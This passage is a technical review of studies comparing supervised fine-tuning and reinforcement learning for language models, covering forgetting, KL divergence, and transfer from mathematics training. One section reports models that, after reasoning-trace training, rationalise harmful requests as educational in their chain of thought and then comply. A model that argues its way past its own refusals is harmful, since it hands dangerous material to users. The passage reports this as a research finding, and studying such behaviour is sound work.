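A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on chemistry still wants it to follow instructions and write programs. Most of the experiments so far measured the skills a model gains from training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also measured how much the model's existing abilities decline. At the same level of new skill, the models trained with SFT had lost more of these abilities than those trained with RL. They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point.

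### Chemistry questions, tool calls and a robot arm

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They measured its old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

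SFT and RL used the same prompts. The SFT demonstrations came from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The RL reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty.

A method can forget less simply by learning less, so the researchers compared the methods at equal levels of new skill. They trained dozens of models with different settings and found the best old-skill score that each method reached at each level. The old scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT did little damage at first and a lot as the model approached high accuracy. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when the researchers repeated SFT on chemistry.

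### A task with five right answers

To find out why reinforcement learning forgets less, Shenfeld and colleagues needed a task small enough to train on to completion hundreds of times. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 images from each of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. For the digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct. If the image showed a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the training label was one of these chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and tested how well it still recognised clothing.

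Most language tasks also have many correct answers, and a demonstration shows only one of them. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. As in the larger experiments, RL reached high accuracy while the old skill declined more slowly than with SFT.

Suppose the network already gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% when it sees a 4. Its answer is always right, so RL has nothing to correct. SFT with the label 0 still moves the other 80% of the probability onto 0, which changes the network a great deal without making it more accurate. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a similar classification task mathematically and shows that correct labels can cause forgetting when they also encode an arbitrary preference among the right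 answers.

### What an unfamiliar answer costs

Now take a base model that is often wrong. It gives one correct answer, A, a probability of 0.30 and another, B, a probability of 0.05. The remaining 0.65 goes to wrong answers. Each of the following trained models is always right, but they lie at different distances from the base model, measured in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms:

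| Trained model | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in their old proportions | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1.05 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

In the top row, both correct answers have become 2.857 times as likely, and log 2.857 is 1.05. In the bottom row, B has become 20 times as likely, and log 20 is 3.00.

RL draws its training answers from the model, which at first writes A six times as often as B. If a demonstrator happens to prefer B, the SFT loss is lowest in the bottom row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the top row, the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(trained‖base). Their proof splits each update into two steps, first keeping the correct answers in their current proportions and then fitting the model to them as closely as possible.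 The proof requires a mathematically convenient family of policies, which neural networks do not generally form. Yue and colleagues found that real RL runs also tend to make answers less varied, but in this example even losing B altogether raises KL(trained‖base) only from 1.05 to 1.20.

The experiments measure the opposite direction, KL(base‖trained), on prompts from the new task. This averages over the base model's answers, so it grows when the trained model becomes less likely to give them, even if they were wrong. It would be infinite in every row of the table, because the trained models there never give the wrong answers that made up 65% of the base model's output. A real model always gives wrong answers some probability. If it gives them a total of 1%, the top row is 2.35 nats. The bottom row is 3.58 nats if the model also gives A 1%. Both directions rank these two rows in the same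 order, but they can rank other models differently, so the theorem supports the measured relationship only indirectly.

### How well the distance predicts forgetting

In the digit task, KL(base‖trained) predicted the loss of clothing recognition very well. A single curve fitted to the runs from both methods accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two SFT labellings gave different trade-offs between new and old skill, but their runs fell on the same curve. The opposite direction, KL(trained‖base), predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved had an R² of at most 0.58.

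A third factor could still explain the correlation, so the researchers also changed the labels. They calculated the ideal label set, which keeps the correct labels in the proportions that the base network already gives them, and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. The resulting network forgot less than the ones trained with RL. They also ran SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and the new network matched the RL-trained one on both digits and clothing. In this task, at least, what the network learned to output mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

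The fit was weaker for language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, which is plausible but untested.

They also rejected the idea that RL forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Many weights stayed the same in their RL runs, but only because the 16-bit number format rounded the smallest updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the weights changed throughout the network and the model performed the same.

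### The model's own answers or its mistakes

To separate the effect of training on the model's own answers from that of pushing down wrong ones, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on chemistry in four ways:

| | Only correct answers | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Offline | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct rollouts a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT with fresh rejection sampling at every step. SimPO, a relative of DPO, raises the probability of demonstrations relative to that of wrong answers, which in this experiment came from another model.

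1–0 REINFORCE preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO, also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. This is good evidence that RL does not need negative examples to protect old abilities. It is weaker evidence about whether negative examples could help SFT, because SimPO's wrong answers came from another model and its loss differs from the SFT loss in other ways.

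The result contradicts the explanation that RL forgets less because it learns from negative examples, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 revision of Lai and Zhao's paper credits selective updates instead. When all rollouts for a prompt get the same score, GRPO does not update the model, whereas SFT pushes it towards the demonstration even if the model already answers correctly or is far from being able to.

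Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 percentage points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. Their direct evidence for selective updates is weaker. When they removed the prompts on which the model rarely or never succeeded, forgetting rose to 4.5 points. The selective-update explanation also overlaps with the on-policy data explanation, because a model that learns only from its own successes cannot be pushed towards an answer it never gives.

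### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, then tested them on the other two as well as on mathematics and safety. Each cell in the table below gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama's change on the trained task in percentage points, followed by its average change on the other tasks.

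| Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown arithmetic | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that uses the raw reward and does not compare rollouts with one another. It learned much less than GRPO on Countdown, but it also did no damage on two of the three tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

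SFT and RL use opposite directions of KL divergence, which had suggested that RL would forget more. SFT should spread the model's probability over everything in the demonstrations, while RL can concentrate on one kind of good answer and drop the rest. To explain why RL forgets less, Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The SFT data all lay at the new target, and covering it drew probability away from the old hump. RL moved the new hump to the target and left the old one almost intact. When the simulated model had only one hump for both purposes, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the version with two humps. That seems reasonable, but the simulation is far simpler than a language model.

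Their most useful comparison examines how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. For one version of SFT, they sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory implies that this dataset is ideal, since it contains the correct answers in the starting model's own proportions. Yet training on it caused severe forgetting. A one-billion-parameter Llama trained on general knowledge this way lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with GRPO.

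The theory may still be right about the ideal policy. KL(base‖trained) was 39.3 in this run and 4.1 with GRPO, so SFT had moved the model far beyond the distribution its data came from, perhaps by fitting the particular wording of a few samples. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass largely solved the problem in Qwen models. Their accuracy was about the same as with ordinary SFT or better, and they forgot little or nothing. This takes much less compute than sampling at every update, as RL does.

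### Where the KL relationship weakens

Chen and colleagues also tested KL(base‖trained) as a predictor and found a Pearson correlation of only 0.52. Squaring it gives an R² of 0.27, well below the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues report for language models. However, the 0.71 comes from a curve, which can fit more closely than a straight line.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from pooling the tasks. The small Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while the small Qwen had a KL of 9.2 after SFT on general knowledge and lost 11.9 points on other tasks. The same KL evidently goes with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. But KL was an unreliable guide to forgetting within tasks too. Chen and colleagues list six pairs of SFT runs, each with one run on the starting model's answers and one on a larger model's. In four of the pairs, the run with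 the larger KL forgot less.

Other tests are also mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness declined as KL grew during training on school mathematics, though less in larger models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six runs per setting. One reason to expect such failures, given in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), is that staying close to the old model on new prompts protects old abilities only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

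The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also complicates the comparison. Lai and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language experiments, the ranges of rates for the two methods overlapped, so the rate alone cannot explain their result, but they may not have tried SFT at the lowest rate that still works. Chen and colleagues did try a lower rate, which reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) is more favourable to SFT. It found that low rates caused little forgetting, and that settings with similar gains on the new task differed greatly in how much the model forgot, a difference that developers would miss if they chose settings only by the new task's score.

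### What changes inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' internal states. They trained two Qwen base models on 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT used chains of thought from a larger model, and RL used only the final answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after RL.

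The researchers then trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the internal states of several models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature matters for reconstructing the fine-tuned model's states but not the base model's, fine-tuning probably introduced it. Most features were common to both models, but SFT introduced many specialised features and dropped many old ones, while RL introduced and dropped few. The features most distinctive of SFT appeared within the first fifth of training and mostly stayed, whereas those most distinctive of RL kept changing until near the end.

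Shi, Han and colleagues next looked at questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not. They found a small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in the other, that were more active in the RL model across five tests. Switching these features off made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, and turning them up in the base model corrected 12% to 56% of its answers. The base model apparently already had much of the necessary knowledge. But because the researchers had selected questions on which one model was right and the other wrong, almost any disturbance would make some right answers wrong and, on multiple-choice questions, some wrong answers right. Repeating the test with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they found.

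The learning rate is a problem here too, since it was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. RL may have changed the model less partly because its updates were smaller. But Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar contrast with overlapping learning rates. They compared each trained model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the base model's. On a measure where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

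A model's outputs can also change more than its internal mechanisms do. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied which attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used for science questions. RL preserved about 68% of the heads the base model used, and SFT about 52%. The RL model also retained more of its old abilities, although its KL from the base model was larger. This counts against KL as a complete explanation, but the researchers tested one small model, started the RL run from the SFT model, and measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one.

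### Keeping abilities and gaining them

None of this shows that RL is better at teaching something new. RL protects old abilities by staying near answers the model already gives, which may even make new ones harder to learn. Whether training in one subject improves another is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how much data SFT receives.

Negative examples made no visible difference to forgetting in the chemistry experiment, but they seemed to help GRPO learn more than SFT in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment.

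RL can also cause forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, it began to do so as the new target moved further away. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot models learned a series of tasks by RL, but this also depended on a large pretrained model and on LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. Removing any one of the three caused severe forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that models forgot how to solve some of them even while training on that same task. Replaying the model's earlier successes helped preserve the range of problems it could solve given many attempts.

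## Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere: what happens when SFT gets more data

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics because the answers are easy to check, and they hope the gains will carry over to other work. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that the gains usually carried over after RL, whereas SFT often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Two studies from 2026 then used more training or more data for SFT, and much of the difference disappeared.

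### The same 47,000 problems

For their main experiment, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, one with SFT and one with RL. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote chains of thought, and the researchers kept those that ended in the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They tested both copies on three groups of four benchmarks each. The last group covers questions about a passage, common sense about time, following precise instructions and spotting hallucinations.

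| Average score | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. SFT's gain on other reasoning was uneven. Its planning score rose from 10.7 to 68.6, while its programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9.

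Published models showed a similar pattern. Huan and colleagues divided each model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics, so a negative ratio means the model got worse elsewhere. On tasks that need little reasoning, the ratio was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. But seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that could already follow instructions, while all six RL models started from base models, which had less instruction-following ability to lose. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the revised s1 dataset fell from 79.1% to 52.8% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, while a 7-billion-parameter RL model rose from 47.4% to 48.4%.

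The main experiment avoids this problem because both copies started from the same base model. But the learning rate was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL, and the amount of data also differed. GRPO sampled 16 answers per problem and went through the problems about one and a half times, so the RL copy learned from about 1.1 million answers, while the SFT copy apparently had one answer per problem.

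Some of SFT's low scores probably reflect the form of the answers. HaluEval, the hallucination test, requires a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT copy scored 2.3%, which suggests that the scoring program often could not find a yes or a no. When *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* gave the same base model one pass of similar SFT, its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 76.0%. The two studies set up the test differently, but SFT evidently does not always destroy this ability.

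The SFT copy also failed in ways that would matter to any user. Huan and colleagues asked both copies to write a resignation email, but to first repeat the request word for word. The RL copy did so. The SFT copy began by discussing what the user wanted, went over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

### Eight passes instead of one

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026) tested whether SFT had stopped too early. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one chain of thought that led to a correct answer. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics and slightly better at programming, but its IFEval score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3%. This was roughly what Huan and colleagues had seen.

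They then trained for eight passes. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Updates | Passes | MATH-500 | Programming | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | ¼ | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

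The researchers call this pattern dip and recovery. A developer who stopped after one pass would conclude that training on mathematics harms instruction-following, and would miss the small improvement that comes with further training.

The answer lengths help explain the dip. The test cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so an average of 28,300 means that many were probably cut off unfinished. The model had learned to write long answers before it could make use of the extra length. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates derived an equation it could not solve, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck and ran out of space. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem but corrected it after trying another method and getting a different result.

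Some models did not recover even with longer training, so part of the original finding still holds for them. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved greatly in mathematics and programming, but its IFEval score was still 42.3% after eight passes, compared with 55.2% before training. InternLM2.5-20B also ended below its starting IFEval score.

Too much training can also lower performance. When the learning rate gradually declined, performance held steady or kept improving over 16 passes through the data. When the researchers doubled the rate and kept it constant, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics, and the answers started to get longer again.

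The researchers also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same 640 updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, with mixed results elsewhere. They do not claim that SFT is better in general, because the runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to the design of its reward. Still, the results make it less plausible that RL is better in general.

### Repeating examples or adding new ones

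A longer run gives the model more updates and also shows it each example more often. To separate the two, the researchers compared three runs of 640 updates:

| Different examples | Examples per update | Passes | AIME 2024 | Programming | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| about 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| about 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

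The last two runs processed the same number of examples, but the model trained for eight epochs on a small set scored nearly 14 points higher on AIME than the model trained for one epoch on a set eight times as large. Long chains of thought seem hard to learn in a single pass.

The first run did better still, which the researchers attribute to its more varied examples. But it also processed eight times as many examples as either of the others, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from variety.

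### Poor solutions and a toy game

The content of the demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. The researchers trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same mathematics problems. One of these contained the verified chains of thought, another contained only the worked solutions that followed those chains, and the third took its solutions from NuminaMath, whose human-written answers are short and sometimes skip steps. MMLU-Pro, in the table below, tests knowledge and reasoning with questions that have up to ten options.

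| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Verified chains of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the chains | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown chains of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Training on NuminaMath lowered every score in the table, even in mathematics, so a study that relied on it could easily conclude that SFT does not generalise. The researchers blame the poor quality of its solutions, but the better solutions also came from a different source. Another Qwen model wrote them, so they were probably closer to what the base model would have written itself.

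The fourth dataset came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 30 from 4, 6 and 9, a player might try 6 × 9 = 54, see that subtracting 4 leaves 50, and start again with (9 − 4) × 6 = 30. The game needs only arithmetic, but training on chains of thought from it raised the model's AIME score to 41.7%, compared with 17.0% after training on short solutions to real mathematics problems. The model presumably learned from the game to try an approach, check it and go back, and then did the same on AIME problems.

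This habit only helps a model that is already capable enough to use it. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than the Qwen model but was weaker at reasoning to begin with. After training on Countdown, its MATH-500 score rose from 53.7% to 54.5%.

### Weak models and lost refusals

Four Qwen3 models trained on the same verified chains of thought also differed widely in how much they improved. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across most subjects, and the 8-billion and 4-billion models improved less. The 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and its answers stayed long throughout training. It had apparently learned to imitate the length of the demonstrations but not their reasoning. A negative result from a small model is therefore weak evidence about what SFT can do for a larger one.

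Training on the verified chains of thought made three larger models comply much more often with harmful requests in a test of 300, although the training data contained only mathematics. Training on the same solutions without the chains of thought increased compliance much less.

Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, argue in their chain of thought that the request might serve an educational purpose, and then provide the harmful details. The researchers searched the answers for phrases that signal such self-justification. The share of answers with enough of these phrases to count as self-justifying was 6.3% before training, 31.0% after training on solutions alone and 67.3% after training on chains of thought. Longer texts have more room for such phrases, which may account for part of the difference. But the share of self-justifying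 answers also rose and fell closely with the share of harmful answers across checkpoints.

Their explanation is that the demonstrations strengthened a general habit of looking for ways round obstacles, and in these cases the obstacle was the refusal. If so, the safety loss and the gains in programming have the same cause, and developers who want those gains should check whether the model has become less safe.

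### Matching the number of answers

Hou and colleagues turned to the imbalance in data between the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. They then built SFT datasets of increasing size from the same problems:

- About 15,000 examples, with one correct answer for nearly every problem. The model that wrote the answers had up to 128 attempts at each problem.
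- 39,623 examples, with as many correct answers to each problem as RL had produced.
- 138,264 examples, with as many answers in total as RL had produced. This set adds 98,641 wrong answers to the correct ones.

They made each dataset in two versions. Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, wrote the answers for one, and the model that had just been through RL wrote them for the other. They also tried mixtures. These are the averages outside mathematics for the smallest and largest datasets:

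| Source of the answers | About 15,000 examples | 138,264 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B in the small dataset, and 90% and 10% in the large one. Matching only the number of correct answers brought SFT to slightly below RL, and matching the total number of answers closed the gap.

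Hou and colleagues' figures support a tie between SFT and RL, although they conclude that SFT can generalise better. The best SFT model scored 44.4 and the RL model 43.8, each with a standard error of about 0.4. The difference of 0.6 is about as large as its standard error. These errors reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each model once. They also picked the best SFT mixture from several. With a second base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

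Training on a larger dataset also involves more updates, so Hou and colleagues ran controls that used roughly the same amount of computing. In one, they trained three times on the 39,623 correct answers. In others, they kept four, two or one of each problem's eight answers and repeated them to match the full amount of training. Results outside mathematics were worse than with the full dataset, so additional answers helped more than repetition.

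This seems to contradict the finding that 2,500 repeated examples beat 20,000 fresh ones. The two experiments probably covered different stages of learning. The runs in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* each processed about 20,000 examples, written in an unfamiliar style by a model with a long chain of thought. Hou and colleagues' runs processed more than 100,000. Repetition may help a model learn a difficult style, and variety may matter more after that.

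### Answers that came from RL

More data made a large difference only when at least some of it came from the RL-trained model. With answers from Qwen3-14B alone, increasing the dataset from about 15,000 examples to 138,264 raised the average score by less than two points and left it seven points behind RL. Building the successful dataset therefore requires running RL first. SFT then transfers the gains from RL to a fresh copy of the base model, much as it did when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one.

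Hou and colleagues don't regard their method as distillation, because they control the share of correct and wrong answers and test the model on subjects outside its training data. Whether or not it is distillation, their experiment shows that the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises as well as one trained by RL, though not that a developer could do without RL.

The result suggests that it matters which model produces the demonstrations, apart from how capable that model is. Qwen3-14B was the stronger model, but the RL-trained model had started from the same base model that was later trained on its answers, so those answers were closer to what the base model would produce. The result for the second base model, Qwen3-8B, fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B belongs to the same generation as Qwen3-14B, and it came within three points of RL when trained on a large dataset of Qwen3-14B's answers.

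### Wrong answers as demonstrations

About 71% of the answers in the largest dataset were wrong. RL had used such answers as examples of what to avoid, but SFT makes them more likely, along with the correct ones, so giving both methods the same number of answers doesn't give them the same information.

Surprisingly, the wrong answers did no visible harm. Hou and colleagues think most of them contained useful steps before the error. They had two models judge 10,000 wrong answers from each dataset, and the intermediate steps were rated entirely or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. The researchers checked 200 of each model's verdicts by hand and disagreed with 3 from one and 15 from the other.

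They also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones, and the average went from 43.7 to 43.4. Correct answers were evidently no better than wrong ones for training, although nearly 89,000 wrong answers remained. The result agrees with the success of the s1 dataset, where almost half the solutions were wrong. In a long chain of thought, the final answer is a small part of what the model learns to imitate.

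### Scores below guessing

Some of the scores behind the averages are also implausible. After SFT on the small dataset from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant called MMLU-Pro+. Guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would get about 10%. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro and the RL model 45.7%. Lack of knowledge alone would not explain a score so far below chance, so the SFT model most likely did not present its answers in the form that the scoring program expected.

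Hou and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but their individual scores for the small datasets allow a rough check. The second column below leaves out both versions of MMLU-Pro:

| Model | All twelve tests | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
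| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the remaining ten tests, SFT with only one answer per problem already matched RL when it used the 70/30 mixture. Most of the gap that the larger datasets closed came from two tests where format probably mattered a lot. Hou and colleagues report only averages for the larger datasets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from better presentation.

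RL's gain may also reflect a better ability to present answers as requested, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than carrying mathematical reasoning over to another subject. Four of the twelve tests, including both versions of MMLU-Pro, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of its ten-point improvement. Its score barely changed on several of the others, such as those on everyday physics and healthcare.

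### Rare methods of solution

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to larger datasets containing more ways of solving a problem. They had a model label the methods in each answer and found 138, from substitution to the pigeonhole principle. A few were very common, but most were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. The RL-trained model's dataset covered 101 methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight.

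Part of this increase follows from the definition. A method that appears in one answer out of 500 appears about 29 times in a dataset of 14,500 answers and about 277 times in a dataset of 138,264, so it passes the threshold only in the larger dataset. The increase can still matter, because a model may need to see a method many times to learn it.

For a more direct test, the researchers removed all answers that used the rarer methods from the training data and replaced them with others. The resulting model used those methods 455 times instead of 550 in its answers to MMLU-Pro, and 40 times instead of 108 in its correct answers. The training data evidently affected which methods the model tried. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the researchers used all of them, 68 more correct answers would raise the score by only about 0.6 percentage points. Rare methods could explain a small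 improvement, but not the difference between training on the small datasets and RL.

A mathematical model gives the idea some support. Suppose every training problem can be solved by any of K methods, but each new problem can be solved by only one of them. For a very simple transformer, Hou and colleagues prove that SFT handles new problems well if the required method makes up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations. If its share is 1/K or less, the transformer gives the right answer at most half the time. With K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. RL learns all K methods equally well, because the reward is the same for every correct answer.

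The last step depends on the proof's unrealistic assumption that RL uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, so that even the rarest method contributes to the update. In practice, RL learns only from the answers it samples, and Yue and colleagues found that RL tends to make a model's answers less varied. The proof shows why SFT needs many examples of a method, but it doesn't reliably predict how many methods RL preserves in practice.

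### Examples of medium difficulty

RL and SFT also differ in which problems they learn from. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* sorts training examples by having the model answer each one eight times. An example is easy if all eight answers are right, hard if all are wrong, and medium otherwise. GRPO learns only from the medium examples, while SFT learns from all three kinds.

To see whether this matters, the researchers ran SFT separately on each group, using equal numbers of examples. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images, to name the objects in photographs. They then tested it on similar photographs and on artistic versions of the same kinds of object:

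| Training examples | Similar photographs | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 |

Hard examples were as useful as medium ones for the training task but lowered the score on the artistic versions by 14 points. They also produced the largest updates during training, so a few of them can have a large effect. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full training set, and even a 5% share lowered the score on the artistic versions by 3.7 points compared with a set with none.

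Removing the hard examples from the training data raised SFT's average score above RL's. The four tests differed from the training data: two involved objects, and two required the model to locate something in an image. SFT on all the examples averaged 57.6, compared with 59.5 for GRPO, the RL method. SFT averaged 60.4 on medium examples alone and 61.1 on easy and medium examples together, though the paper prints the latter as 62.1.

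This is good evidence that the choice of examples contributes to RL's advantage in tasks of this kind, but it may not apply as well to reasoning. The target in the photograph task was a single word that had to match the official label exactly, so some hard examples may have been images that the model gave another reasonable name. Training on such labels would teach little more than a naming convention. In s1 and LIMO, by contrast, difficult problems were the most useful, but their demonstrations contained full chains of thought that showed how to reach the answer.

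Two results suggest that the idea also applies to reasoning to some extent. When the researchers trained on school problems with images and chains of thought from a larger model, SFT on the medium examples averaged 55.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 53.9 for SFT on everything and 53.1 for GRPO. Hou and colleagues also made a dataset of about 10,000 examples by keeping only the problems that their model had solved at least once during RL. It led to better results outside mathematics than the set of 15,000.

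A developer can make this selection without running RL. In the image experiments, filtered SFT was three to five times as fast as GRPO, including sorting time. Sorting still requires eight sampled answers per example and a reliable way to check them, so it works only for tasks on which RL would also have been possible.

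## Dynamic fine-tuning and on-policy distillation: changing how demonstrations are used

Choosing examples by difficulty changes which demonstrations a model trains on, but leaves the SFT loss as it is. Dynamic fine-tuning keeps the demonstrations and changes how much each token counts in the loss. In on-policy distillation, the model in training writes the text itself and a teacher model scores every token. Both methods are meant to provide some of the benefits of RL while keeping SFT's feedback on every token.

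### SFT written as RL

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) comes from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They begin by writing the SFT update in the same form as the RL update. For a prompt x, RL moves the model's parameters in the direction

E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where the model samples the answer y, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. SFT moves them in the direction ∇ log π(y\*|x), where y\* is the demonstration.

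Now suppose the model samples answers and earns a reward only when it happens to write y\* exactly. This happens with probability π(y\*|x), so the reward has to be 1/π(y\*|x) for the average to equal the SFT update:

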